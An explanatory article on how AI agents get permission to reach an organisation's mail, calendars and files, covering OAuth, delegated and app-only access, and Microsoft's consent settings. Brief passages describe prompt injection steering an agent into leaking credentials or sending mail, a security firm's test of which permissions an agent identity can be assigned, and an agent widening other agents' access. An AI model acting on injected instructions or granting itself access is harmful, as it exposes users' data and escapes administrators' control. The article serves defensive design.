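# User, administrator and pre-authorised consent for AI agents: who can authorise what an agent does

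## What does it mean to consent to an AI agent's access?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide on actions and carries them out through other systems. It might read a mailbox, change a customer record or book a room. Anything an agent may need to access, such as a mailbox, file store, calendar or business application, is a resource. Consent is the act of giving an agent permission to access a resource, which someone must do before the agent can access it. The service that controls access to the resource records the consent so that software can check it later instead of requesting it again.

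Consent may come from the user the agent works for, or from an administrator who decides for a whole organisation. Sometimes permission is already in place when the agent first connects, so nobody is asked. The amount of data that a single decision opens up differs considerably between these arrangements.

Take an invented firm of 400 people, with one AI agent that does three jobs:

- Job A moves meetings on Alice's calendar when she asks.
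- Job B sorts Alice's mail overnight.
- Job C reads all 400 calendars each night to plan the use of meeting rooms.

The firm keeps its mail and calendars in a tenant, which is its own area of a shared online service, with its own users, data and administrators. The same software does all three jobs, but the jobs differ in whose data it accesses and whether Alice is at her desk while it works.

### Why not hand over the password?

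The crudest way to let the agent into Alice's calendar is to give it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving a password to any outside program. The program has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets far more access than it needs, and Alice can't limit that access to her calendar or make it expire after a week. To cut off one program, she must change the password, which cuts off all the others. A break-in at any of them exposes the password and everything it protects.

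Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or document that an agent will read, a trick known as prompt injection, and so steer its language model into revealing any credentials it holds. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) therefore bars the model itself from any access to the agent's credentials. The paper is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also published Hardt's standard.

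According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that give any program presenting them access to a service. The rest let agents use people's credentials.

### How OAuth grants limited access

OAuth is the standard by which one program gets limited access to another without the user's password. It has four roles. The *resource owner* is whoever can grant access to the resource. The *client* is the program that requests access, here the agent. The *resource server* holds the data. The *authorisation server* obtains the owner's approval and issues the credentials that the resource server accepts. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in with a server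 that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a credential of its own.

In job A, the first time Alice asks for a meeting to move, the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the authorisation server, along with a list of the permissions it is requesting.
2. The authorisation server signs Alice in and asks whether she approves.
3. If she does, the server sends her browser back to the agent with a code.
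4. The agent proves its own identity to the authorisation server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent sends the access token with each request to the calendar service, which checks it and moves the meeting.

Each permission listed in step 1 is a scope, a named permission such as "read mail" or "edit calendar". The service's authorisation server defines the scopes and what each one means. The access token is a short-lived credential tied to certain scopes. When it expires, the agent can get a new one without asking Alice again if it also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it presents only to the authorisation server. The new access token can carry the same scopes or fewer.

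Hardt defines the resource owner as any "entity capable of granting access", which need not be a person. The woman with the photos plainly owns them, but Alice's work calendar sits in her employer's tenant, where an administrator may be able to give an agent access without her involvement. OAuth provides a way to record that decision but doesn't settle who in a firm should make it.

### Identity, rights, grants and instructions

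Much of the confusion about agents and permission comes from running together four separate facts.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as confirming who or what an entity is, and authorisation as determining what it may then do. When Alice signs in, her firm's identity provider checks that she is Alice and confirms this to other services. The agent has to prove its own identity separately, and neither proof gives it permission to do anything.

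Alice's own rights do not depend on the agent. She can edit her calendar and perhaps approve invoices up to some amount, as she could before the firm had an agent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that OAuth scopes limit what a program may do on a user's behalf but do not define what the user may do. The resource server still decides whether to allow access.

The grant is what someone has allowed the agent to do. The agent can't use Alice's right to approve invoices unless someone grants it a scope for the finance system.

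The instruction comes last. Kasselman and colleagues call it the agent's mission. It is a task, usually in ordinary language, that the agent must turn into a list of resources and access requests before it asks for authorisation. Their draft doesn't cover how the agent should do this. So a standard covers the request for a calendar scope, but the step from "sort out my Thursday" to that request depends on the agent's own planning.

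An instruction to an agent is also a poor substitute for an enforced limit. Suppose Alice tells the agent to touch only Thursday's meetings, but the scope she approved covers her whole calendar. The calendar service never receives her instruction. It checks the token, which would also allow a change to Friday. South and colleagues make a similar argument about buying a flight. A user could paste card details into the conversation and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but the budget holds only if the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it. They prefer a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces a spending limit itself.

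Kasselman and colleagues think a click on "yes" in the agent's own chat window is not enough to give it access to a protected resource. They want the agent to use that click to obtain a grant from the authorisation server first.

### Delegated and app-only access

An agent can have delegated or app-only access. With delegated access, it acts on behalf of a particular user and cannot do anything that user isn't allowed to do. With app-only access, it acts under its own identity, with no user involved, and only the permissions granted to the agent limit it.

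App-only permissions can give a program much broader access than delegated ones. In Microsoft's example, a program with the delegated form of the Files.Read.All permission can read the files that the signed-in user can open, while a program with the app-only form can read every file in the tenant.

Job A is a simple case of delegated access. Job C looks like a case for app-only access, since a search of 400 calendars isn't done on behalf of any single employee. The distinction is older than AI agents, as Hardt's standard already let a program obtain access "on its own behalf". Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, makes the same distinction as Microsoft. It has a "delegate" mode, in which the system checks the user's access, and an "ambient" mode for background tasks, in which the system checks the agent's access.

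An agent can act under a user's delegated authority while the user is away, so Microsoft's description of delegated agents as "attended" and app-only agents as "unattended" can mislead. Alice is asleep while job B sorts her mail, but the agent could still be using a refresh token to work under authority she delegated the day before.

### Three models of consent

Delegated and app-only describe the access. The consent models describe how the agent comes to have it.

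| Model | Who decides | When | For whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| User consent | The user | At a prompt, when the agent asks | That user's: only what he or she can reach |
| Administrator consent | An authorised administrator | Usually before staff use the agent, or when a request needs an administrator's approval | Delegated access for all users, or app-only access to whatever the permission covers |
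| Pre-authorisation | The resource's owner or an administrator | Before the agent asks, so no prompt appears | Whatever the earlier arrangement covers |

The terms user, administrator and pre-authorised consent follow Microsoft's documentation. In Microsoft's system, users can consent to delegated access to their own data, while app-only access generally needs an administrator's consent. In Microsoft's narrower sense, pre-authorisation means that the owner of the resource application approves certain permissions in advance, so users are never prompted for them. Microsoft also uses the word for permissions that an agent inherits from a "blueprint", a template for creating agents.

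Job A seems a clear case for user consent, and Microsoft's page on authorising agents has nearly the same example, in which Alice consents to an agent scheduling her meetings and it can manage only her calendar. Microsoft's own system may no longer work this way. According to an August entry in *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an outside record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, users who try to consent interactively to one of Microsoft's agent identities get an error, and an administrator must pre-authorise the delegated permissions instead. The access would still be delegated and limited to Alice's own rights, but an administrator would decide whether to grant it. This is Microsoft's rule, not a feature of OAuth, but it is a good reason to distinguish the kind of access from the kind of consent.

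### What agents change

AI agents use OAuth more or less unchanged. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as the primary method for authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. OAuth fits agents imperfectly, because the ordinary exchange suits a person who answers a prompt to let one program use one service for a purpose that both understand.

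A printing service has a known purpose, so its developer can say in advance that it needs photos, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. South (2025) adds in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, that a button or a form gives a clear record of what the user meant, whereas an agent may have to infer it from a forwarded email thread or a photographed invoice. Ibrahim and Li object that agents can come up with actions no scope listed. Scopes are still useful because a resource server can refuse a request that falls outside the token, but they are hard to choose. If the developer asks for few scopes, the agent will keep stopping, but if the developer asks for many, Alice approves far more than most tasks need. Booth and colleagues leave open how to set the least privilege an agent needs when its actions are hard to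 predict.

The next difficulty is that the user may be away when the agent needs new permission. OAuth has never required the user to stay present, and a refresh token can keep job B running all night, but the token cannot extend the agent's access beyond what Alice approved. If the agent finds at 3 a.m. that sorting a message properly means opening a file store she never approved, nobody is there to grant access. South locates the problem in exactly those actions that the original grant did not cover.

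Chains of services cause further problems. If the agent reaches Alice's calendar through an MCP server, a program that offers the calendar to AI applications as a tool, the agent needs authorisation to use the server, and the server needs authorisation to use the calendar. South found in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised the second authorisation, and that developers often built their own. Kasselman and colleagues now advise that the tool exchange the token it receives for a new one, and warn against passing on the original. The chain grows longer when agents hand work to other agents. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a coding agent passes a task to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf, which would require several nested tokens under OAuth.

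Experts disagree about how much of this requires something new. Otsuka and colleagues grant that OAuth handles a single handover of authority well, but they regard the remaining gaps as structural and think engineering alone won't close them. Kasselman and colleagues set out to combine existing protocols rather than propose a new one. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version, so the standards bodies are at least starting with existing protocols. According to South, OAuth works well inside one organisation while the user is present, but may fall short once an agent works later, crosses into other organisations or acts for several people at once. Job A is one of the easier cases by South's account, because Alice is at her desk and her calendar is inside the firm's own tenant.

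## What can one user authorise, and where does that stop?

In Job A, one of the simplest cases of user consent, the agent moves meetings on Alice's own calendar at her request while she is at her desk. She can give the agent only the access she has, and her employer may stop her from giving some or all of it.

### How a user's consent works

Once the agent has sent Alice to the authorisation server and she has signed in, the server has to work out whether it needs to ask her anything. Microsoft documents this part in detail, and other OAuth systems work in much the same way:

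1. The server checks whether Alice or an administrator has already approved the scopes in the agent's request. Microsoft's example has two, one to read the user's calendar and one to send mail as the user.
2. If nobody has, the server shows Alice a prompt with the agent's name and the permissions it is requesting.
3. If Alice accepts, the server stores a grant, which records the agent, the user and the scopes.

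The agent can then collect its access token. The next time Alice signs in, the server finds the stored grant at step 1 and shows no prompt, so she might go months without a reminder that she approved the agent. Curity's *User consent best practices in the age of AI agents*, from a company that sells authorisation servers, describes the same pattern outside Microsoft: a program usually asks once, and asks again only if it requests different permissions.

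Microsoft adds two permissions to the first consent automatically. One lets the program sign Alice in and read her profile. The other gives it refresh tokens, so it can keep working after she has gone home.

Curity also wants the prompt to show which application is requesting access and what it will do with the user's data, without clutter or vagueness. An agent's developer can identify the application more easily than explain how it will use the data. "Read your mail" describes the access accurately, but the agent will decide what to do with the mail later, when it has a task.

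### Asking for everything at once, or as needs arise

A developer can register every permission the agent might need and request them all in one prompt. This keeps the code simple, but Microsoft warns that a long list can discourage people from approving it. With incremental consent, the agent instead starts with the minimum permissions and requests more as Alice uses more of its features. Each new approval adds to the permissions she has already granted.

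Incremental consent seems the better fit for an agent, whose needs emerge as it works. Asking in stages gives the user smaller decisions to make, but in Microsoft's system it doesn't limit the agent's access token to the task at hand. Each token works for only one resource and contains every permission the program holds for that resource. Calendars and mail both sit behind Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data. If Alice approves calendar access in March and sending mail in June, then from June the token the agent uses to move a meeting can also send mail. An attacker who hijacks the agent through a malicious meeting invitation could use that token to send mail from her account.

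When an administrator approves an agent on everyone's behalf, Microsoft's approval page shows only the permissions the developer registered in advance, not those the agent's code will request later. Microsoft therefore recommends that developers register any permission that needs an administrator's approval, even if the agent asks users for the rest in stages.

### The overlap rule

With delegated access, two things limit what the agent can reach:

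*agent's reach = what the granted scopes cover ∩ what the user may access*

The symbol ∩ means the overlap, or whatever is in both sets.

Suppose Alice's firm stores 200,000 files and Alice can open 3,000 of them. If she grants an agent the scope "read all files", the agent can read only those 3,000, because it can't exceed her own rights. The scope can limit the agent further. If Alice grants only a calendar scope, the agent can't read any files, and if she grants only a reading scope, it can't edit files that she could edit herself.

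The grant records scopes, not a list of files, so the files the agent can read change as Alice's rights change. If she joins a project and gains access to another 500 files, the agent can read 3,500 instead of 3,000 without a new prompt. If she leaves the project and loses that access, the agent loses it too. A finance director who can open 150,000 files would see the same prompt as Alice, and approving it would let the agent read all of them.

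Alice's 3,000 files probably include many that colleagues wrote and shared with her, and the agent can read those too. Microsoft says in its guidance for administrators that users can't give an app access to another user's information, but that is true only of files Alice can't open.

The overlap rule offers the least protection when the user has broad access. A senior administrator may have access to most of the tenant. Microsoft deals with this by blocking certain permissions for agents. For example, even an administrator cannot grant one of Microsoft's agent identities Directory.AccessAsUser.All, which would let the agent work in the organisation's directory of users and groups as the signed-in user.

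The rule also requires the resource server to check Alice's rights as well as the token. Microsoft's file service does this. An in-house system that accepted any token with the right scope without checking her rights would give the agent everything the scope covers.

### Acting for Alice without posing as her

Alice may sign in to a chat app rather than to the agent. The app passes her request to the agent, which then calls the calendar service. Her token for the chat app doesn't work at the calendar service. The usual solution is an on-behalf-of exchange, in which a service swaps the user's token for a new one that works at the next service.

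Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out the exchange for agents. It involves the agent's blueprint, the template from which the firm created it.

1. Alice signs in to the chat app, which obtains a token addressed to the blueprint and sends it on.
2. The blueprint proves its own identity to Microsoft's authorisation server and receives a second token, which is tied to the particular agent that will act.
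3. The agent presents both tokens and asks for access to the calendar.
4. The server checks that Alice's token is addressed to this blueprint, and that the second token comes from the same blueprint and matches this agent. It then issues a token for the calendar service.

If the agent tries to exchange a token of Alice's that is addressed to another service, such as Microsoft Graph, the server rejects it. Someone who steals Alice's token would also need the agent's credentials to complete the exchange. The exchange creates no new permission, so the agent still needs a grant for the calendar scope.

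TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, calls the result a composite token because it preserves the user's identity and attributes the action to the agent. The calendar service can apply Alice's rights, and her firm can still tell that the agent moved the meeting.

An agent can also pose as Alice, for example by using her password or taking over a session in which she has already signed in. The calendar service then treats the agent as Alice. No grant limits the agent, so its access extends beyond the overlap to everything Alice can do, including opening her 3,000 files, using her mail and approving invoices. The logs record the agent's actions under her name. To stop the agent, the firm may have to sign Alice out too.

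*Agent Auth* (2026), a September announcement by WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to developers, describes borrowing a user's session and using a long-lived API key as the two bad options developers have had for their agents. The company's new product, still in early access, issues short-lived tokens that identify the agent, the user or organisation it acts for, and the agent's own permissions.

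*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) aims for similar results using existing OAuth mechanisms wherever possible. An agent would obtain a signed-in user's consent and then narrow its authority through token exchange. Each token would work at only one resource, and only for the client that received it, so a thief couldn't use a stolen copy. The proposal is an individual's draft and not yet a standard.

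A token that identifies both parties only helps an investigator if the logs also identify both. While Microsoft's agent identities were in preview, Microsoft acknowledged that its audit logs didn't distinguish them from other identities. An agent's actions looked like any other application's, so administrators had to look up the identity or compare the entry with the sign-in logs to find out that an agent was responsible.

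### How organisations limit user consent

OAuth doesn't require a firm to let Alice decide. In Microsoft's system, an administrator can choose among several settings, which Microsoft describes roughly as follows:

| Setting | What users can approve |
|---|---|
| User consent off | Nothing new; an administrator has to approve |
| Limited user consent | Permissions that the firm has classed as low impact, for programs from verified publishers or from the firm's own tenant |
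| Open user consent | Any permission that doesn't itself require an administrator, for any program |

Microsoft has confirmed the identity of a verified publisher. This helps against impostors, but it is not evidence that an agent will behave well. The firm has to put some work into the low-impact list, since users can approve only the permissions it has put there.

Turning off user consent affects only new requests. Staff can keep using programs they approved earlier, so a firm that changes the setting because of a worrying agent also has to deal with the grants that agent already holds.

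A firm can let blocked users request approval from an administrator. Alice sees a message that says "Approval required", types a justification and sends it to the administrators who review such requests. She gets an email when one of them approves, denies or blocks her request. During the preview, this workflow did not work properly for requests from Microsoft's agent identities, so users had to contact an administrator themselves.

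Firms with more specific needs can write their own consent policies, with conditions on the program, its publisher and the permissions it requests. Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* explains that the system evaluates each policy separately, and a user needs only one of them to allow the request. An exclusion in one policy therefore doesn't stop a user from consenting under another.

Some scopes need an administrator's consent whatever the firm's settings. Microsoft's examples include reading every user's full profile and writing to the organisation's directory. Even when these are delegated permissions, which don't let an agent exceed the user's own rights, the user can't grant them.

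Google Workspace, Google's office suite, has similar settings to Microsoft's. Administrators can trust, limit or block individual outside apps that request access to the organisation's data.

### Microsoft's default has tightened since 2025

New tenants start with another setting, under which Microsoft maintains the rules and updates them as its security advice changes. This setting lets users approve any delegated permission that doesn't require an administrator, except those on a list that has grown quickly.

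Microsoft (2025) announced the first change in June 2025 and applied it between mid-July and August. In September the list still had only four entries, which covered reading and editing all the files and SharePoint sites that a user can access. In October, Microsoft extended the restrictions to mail, calendars, chats and online meetings (*Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025). According to Topedia's blog post *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*, Microsoft was due to finish the rollout by late November.

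By late June 2026 the documented list had 28 Microsoft Graph permissions. Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) adds eight more, for contacts, people and tasks, which would bring the total to 36. Microsoft plans to complete the change in early July.

Calendars.ReadWrite, the permission to edit a calendar, is on the list, so Alice can't approve job A in a new tenant with the default settings, even if the agent is registered as an ordinary application. She can't approve the "read all files" scope from the earlier example either. An administrator would have to approve both, though the overlap rule would still confine the agent to her calendar or her 3,000 files.

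There are several exceptions:

- Tenants with their own consent policies are not affected.
- Consents that users gave before a change still work, so Alice might have an agent that a colleague who joined last week can't approve.
- Users can still approve mail permissions for a few popular mail programs. *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), an outside record of an August change to the documentation, has six, among them Apple Mail and Thunderbird. An agent that the firm built itself would not qualify.

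The list is also uneven because it includes permission to read mail but not Mail.Send, which lets a program send mail as the user. Under the published rules, Alice could let an agent send messages in her name even when she couldn't let it read her inbox. If an attacker might manipulate the agent, sending mail doesn't look safer than reading it.

Microsoft's changes are meant to give administrators more control over outside programs' access to the organisation's data. This is a reasonable aim, because one employee's mailbox can hold a lot that matters to the firm. But the restriction could lead to broader grants. If Alice asks for help with her own calendar, the administrator may find it easiest to approve the agent for all 400 employees. Microsoft lets administrators grant delegated access for one user, but only through the Graph interface or a script.

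### Scopes that a firm defines itself

Microsoft's list of exceptions covers Microsoft's own services. A firm that builds its own finance system can define scopes for it, and Microsoft can't know how sensitive those scopes are. Microsoft Q&A's *Azure Web App*, a thread on the company's help forum, quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that custom application scopes "aren't considered high-privilege" and so don't need an administrator's consent.

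Suppose the developers of the finance system create a scope called "approve invoices" and leave its default setting unchanged. Alice could grant that scope to an agent if the firm allows open user consent or uses Microsoft's default policy. Under Microsoft's default policy, however, she couldn't let the agent look at her calendar. An administrator who had studied Microsoft's list of 36 permissions might well assume, wrongly, that it included anything as serious as approving invoices.

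The developers can prevent this by marking the scope as requiring an administrator's consent. The limited setting would also prevent it, since it lets users approve only permissions the firm has classed as low impact. Otherwise, the main protection is the finance system's own check on Alice's rights, which stops an agent working for her from approving an invoice above her limit.

The thread also includes the broader suggestion that a developer could avoid administrator consent by adding a custom scope to a request for other permissions. This seems wrong. A permission such as reading every user's full profile itself requires administrator consent, and nothing in Microsoft's description of the consent process suggests that adding a harmless scope to the request would change that.

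### Can users consent to Microsoft's agent identities?

The default policy applies to programs in general. Agents that use Microsoft's special agent identities face another restriction, and Microsoft's documents have contradicted each other about it.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* described how developers could build a consent link for an agent to post in a chat. The user would open the link, sign in and approve the scopes. This only recorded the user's consent and returned no token. Microsoft specified that the link should contain the agent identity's ID, not its blueprint's. Another June version of the page offered this method alongside a second one, in which an agent inherits permissions from its blueprint.

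*Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* records the warning that such attempts fail, which Microsoft added to its page on the on-behalf-of exchange on 11 August. They fail with error AADSTS82014. The permissions need to be pre-authorised on the blueprint, where an administrator must have consented to them. A second edit the same day made explicit that the restriction applies to the individual agents created from a blueprint. Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China still had the warning on 3 September.

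The answer, as of early September 2026, is therefore no. The two sets of instructions contradict each other: the June page recommended requesting consent in the agent identity's own name, and the August page says that this request fails. The August text is newer and gives the exact error. It is less clear whether Microsoft changed how the system works or corrected instructions that had never worked. The revised page still says that on-behalf-of access "requires consent from users to access their data", which is hard to reconcile with the warning below it.

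Alice still has to sign in, because the exchange requires her token, and the agent still can't exceed her rights. Her rights remain one side of the overlap rule, but an administrator now chooses the scopes on the other side.

The restriction doesn't cover every agent in a Microsoft tenant. Agents created before May 2026 with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, may still use the older identities that ordinary applications have. Microsoft began gradually rolling out tools for moving them to agent identities on 24 August, according to *System-preferred authentication rolls out to first-factor sign-ins for managed Entra tenants* (2026), a weekly digest of Microsoft's changes. Until a firm has moved its older agents, it could have an old and a new agent that do the same job for Alice. The older one could ask for her consent, if the firm's policy allows it, while the newer one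 would need an administrator's.

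## What does an administrator authorise for everyone?

Microsoft uses "admin consent" for two different decisions. An administrator can approve delegated access for every user at once, so that 400 employees don't each have to approve the same calendar agent. Each employee's own rights still limit what the agent can do for that employee. The administrator can also grant an agent app-only access, which lets it work without a signed-in user and isn't limited by any employee's rights.

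### One user, every user or no user

The two are easy to confuse because Microsoft gives some permissions, such as Files.Read.All, the same name in both forms. For the firm with 200,000 files, the possibilities are:

| Grant of "read all files" | Whose sign-in the agent relies on | Files the agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated, for Alice only | Alice's | The 3,000 that Alice can open |
| Delegated, for all users | That of whichever user it is working for | 3,000 for Alice, 150,000 for the finance director |
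| App-only | Nobody's | All 200,000 |

Alice can make the first grant herself if the firm's settings allow it, or an administrator can make it on her behalf. The second, tenant-wide grant gives the agent no more access to Alice's files, but it also covers everyone else, including colleagues who would have refused if asked. By default, it also lets every user in the firm use the program. To limit use to some staff, the firm has to require user assignment and then choose the people or groups.

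The number of files exposed in the second row can also approach that in the third. If all 400 employees use the agent, its tokens will together cover every file that at least one of them can open, which could be most of the 200,000. An attacker who took over the agent might then get nearly as many files as with an app-only grant. However, the attacker would have to collect them user by user, and would get nothing through an employee who had never signed in to the agent.

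With an app-only grant, a board paper that only three directors can open is as readable to the agent as the canteen menu.

Microsoft also keeps different records of the two decisions. A delegated grant produces an *oAuth2PermissionGrant*, and an app-only grant produces an *appRoleAssignment*. The delegated record has a field for the type of consent, which is "Principal" for one user (the first row of the table) or "AllPrincipals" for everyone (the second row). An administrator has to check both kinds of record to see everything an agent can do, because checking only the delegated grants could miss the broadest access in the tenant.

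### How an administrator grants app-only access

One of Microsoft's examples is an agent that draws organisation charts. It needs to read every employee's profile, and it may run when nobody is signed in, so it requests the app-only form of User.Read.All. Microsoft describes two ways to grant it. The first uses a consent link:

1. The agent's developer builds a link that contains the agent identity's ID and the permission it needs. The agent can send this link to an administrator in a chat window.
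2. The administrator opens the link, signs in and approves the permission. The browser then shows a blank page.
3. Microsoft's system stores an appRoleAssignment for the agent.
4. The agent requests a new access token. Any token it already holds lacks the new permission.

The second way is for an administrator to create the appRoleAssignment directly, without the link. The administrator uses a script or Microsoft Graph and enters the IDs of the agent, the service it will call and the permission. This suits a firm that sets up many agents, but the administrator sees no consent page first, and Microsoft warns that the grant takes effect immediately, without review or confirmation. The agent still needs a new token before it can use the permission.

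Even with a consent page, administrators may not review the permissions thoroughly, because a single request can contain about 155 delegated permissions and about 300 app-only ones. Microsoft tells administrators to review the permissions carefully, which is realistic for a list of five but less so for a list of hundreds.

When an administrator grants tenant-wide consent to a program again, the new grant may remove permissions included in the earlier one. Permissions that users approved for themselves remain. An administrator who approves a new version of an agent could therefore break a job that relied on the earlier permissions.

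### Which administrators may consent

Microsoft has dozens of administrator roles, and only some of them can approve an agent. Its page on tenant-wide consent and its overview of Graph permissions together give these rules:

| Role | Delegated access for all users | App-only access to Microsoft Graph | App-only access to other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
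| Application Administrator, Cloud Application Administrator, AI Administrator | Yes | No | Yes |

A firm can also create a custom role with the power to grant particular permissions.

The stricter rule protects the data behind Microsoft Graph, such as mail, calendars and files, but not the firm's own systems. If the developers of the finance system define an app-only permission to approve invoices, any of the five roles in the table could grant it to an agent. The firm may consider that permission more dangerous than one to read everyone's calendar, which only the two senior roles could grant.

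The AI Administrator role has gained most of its power over consent within a year. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that AI Administrators could deploy agents once a Global Administrator had consented. On 6 March 2026, Microsoft announced that AI Administrators would be able to grant tenant-wide consent themselves, except for app-only access to Microsoft Graph (*AI Admin RBAC updates*, 2026). Microsoft wanted routine work on agents to go ahead without waiting for a Global Administrator. By late June, the role's description also included managing an organisation's policies for consent requests and the full life cycle of agents, according to *Ai Administrator* (2026), an outside record of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

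The AI Administrator role changed again in September. Asböck (2026), in *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID*, reports that from 18 September Microsoft added, removed and re-added a permission that controls delegated grants. Before then, the role could only read basic information about these grants. Asböck concludes that AI Administrators can now consent to delegated permissions for programs and agents but can't revoke them, and notes that the update doesn't cover app-only grants.

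This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own account. Microsoft had promised the power in its March notice, six months earlier, and the China cloud edition of its consent page already listed the AI Administrator role on 7 September. Microsoft may have updated the documentation before the system, or AI Administrators may already have been able to approve agents on the consent page, and the September change let them create the underlying records as well. Either way, a firm should now assume that anyone with this role can approve an agent's delegated access to all 400 employees' data. Microsoft's page also lists a power beyond those in Asböck's post, which is approving app-only access to services other than Graph.

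Asböck lists seven other roles with the same permission. They include User Administrator and two roles for outside support partners, none of which appear on Microsoft's page about who may grant tenant-wide consent. A firm that reviews only the roles on that page may have missed people who hold the permission.

According to Microsoft's notice of the March changes, AI Administrators control agents' credentials, so one person can create an agent, hold the credentials it signs in with and approve its delegated access for the whole firm. Microsoft says the changes preserve a clear separation of duties, and app-only access to Graph does still need approval from a more senior administrator. A small firm may have no choice but to give one person all three powers, while a larger one could give the AI Administrator role to people who don't build agents.

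### The request form that doesn't work for agents

In June 2026, after agent identities had moved from preview to general release, Microsoft was still warning that its approval-request workflow "doesn't work correctly" for permissions that agent identities request, and telling users to contact an administrator themselves.

Alice can do that by email, but the administrator then receives the request by whatever route Alice chooses and may not get the written justification that the form would have required. When an administrator approves an outside developer's blueprint in a customer's tenant, Microsoft does not notify the developer, who has to query the system to find out.

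### What no administrator can grant

Microsoft blocks some access for its agent identities, no matter who approves it. It explains that many of its most powerful functions "assume a human administrator with careful intent". An agent works fast and on a large scale, so it might use those functions to delete users or change security settings before anyone noticed.

The restriction covers directory roles and permissions. An administrator can't make an agent a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator. Agents also can't have custom directory roles or join the groups that firms use to assign roles.

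Microsoft also blocks about 60 Graph permissions for agents. They include:

- changing any user's account or resetting passwords
- managing all the applications in the tenant
- reading the recovery keys for encrypted disks
- reading all chats
- creating grants, whether delegated or app-only.

The last of these matters most for consent, because an agent that could create grants could approve its own access. If a developer lists a blocked permission among those an agent requires, the system rejects the request with an error.

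Files.Read.All is also on the list. The block probably applies to the app-only form, since *Files & SharePoint Graph API*, a page from one of Microsoft's software projects, describes an administrator approving the delegated form for an agent's own user account. If so, no administrator could give one of Microsoft's agent identities the app-only access to 200,000 files in the earlier table. An administrator could still give that access to an agent the firm had registered as an ordinary application, because the list applies only to agent identities.

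The list may also interfere with job C, which reads 400 calendars each night. It includes Calendars.Read, the permission to read calendars, but omits Calendars.ReadWrite, which also allows changes. A firm that couldn't get Calendars.Read might grant Calendars.ReadWrite instead, which would give the agent more access than it needed. The list also seems to protect the firm's files better than its mail, because it omits Mail.Read, which in its app-only form would let an agent read every mailbox.

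Compass Security (2026), a security company, tried to assign more than a thousand permissions, across dozens of services, to an agent identity, and the system refused roughly a tenth of them. That proportion means little by itself, since most permissions are fairly harmless. More seriously, some of the permissions the company could assign allow much the same changes as blocked ones. It also found no restriction on the roles an agent could be given in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, where an agent could even become the owner of a resource. The research took about two weeks, and Microsoft may since have changed some of what it found.

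The directory roles that Microsoft allows agents to hold include Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator, which manage a firm's mail, shared sites and chats. Microsoft describes the allowed roles as "lower privileged", such as roles that only read data, but these three go further than that. An agent could be made an administrator of the chat service even though it can't get permission to read all chats.

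The AI Administrator role is also on the list. Microsoft elsewhere classes this role as privileged, and since September the role has included control over delegated grants. Agents can't have the Graph permission to create such grants, but a firm could apparently give an agent this role, which has the same power. It is unclear whether the consent system would accept an agent's approval, but if it did, one agent could approve another's access to everyone's data.

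Some strong roles should arguably stay open to agents. An agent that manages a mail system can't do much without authority over mail, and a firm blocked by the limit on agents' roles could register the agent as an ordinary application, which the limit doesn't cover. But this argument is stronger for roles that run a single service than for one that can widen other agents' access.

### Smaller grants and grants that expire

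An administrator doesn't have to choose between one employee's data and the whole tenant. Microsoft describes several ways to give an agent access of its own to something smaller:

- In Exchange, the mail service, an administrator can give an agent one mailbox or a few. An agent that answers customers could have the support mailbox and no others.
- In Teams, the chat service, an agent can have access to the channels and messages of one team.
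- In Azure, an agent can have a role on a single resource, such as one vault of keys and passwords.

The Teams arrangement, which Microsoft calls resource-specific consent, also changes who decides. An authorised user can give an agent access to one team's data but not to other teams' data.

Giving an agent access to particular files takes two steps, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026). An administrator first consents to a limited permission, which gives no access by itself. Someone then has to grant the agent access to particular files, folders or lists. If the firm keeps its room-booking rules in a folder of 40 files, an agent with app-only access to that folder could read only those 40 files out of 200,000. The names of these permissions end in "Selected". None are on Microsoft's blocked list, so they may suit agent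 identities that can't have Files.Read.All.

Another option is to give the agent its own user account. Microsoft offers a type of account for agents that need a mailbox or a place in a Teams channel. The account has no password, and only one agent can use it. An administrator approves delegated permissions for that account alone, and the overlap rule applies to the account's rights instead of Alice's. The agent can read what colleagues share with it, as a new employee could.

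These grants are harder to manage than a single tenant-wide one because somebody has to keep adding and removing mailboxes, teams and folders. They also limit what an agent can reach only if it doesn't hold the broad permission too. For example, a grant for one mailbox doesn't restrict an agent that also has app-only access to all mail.

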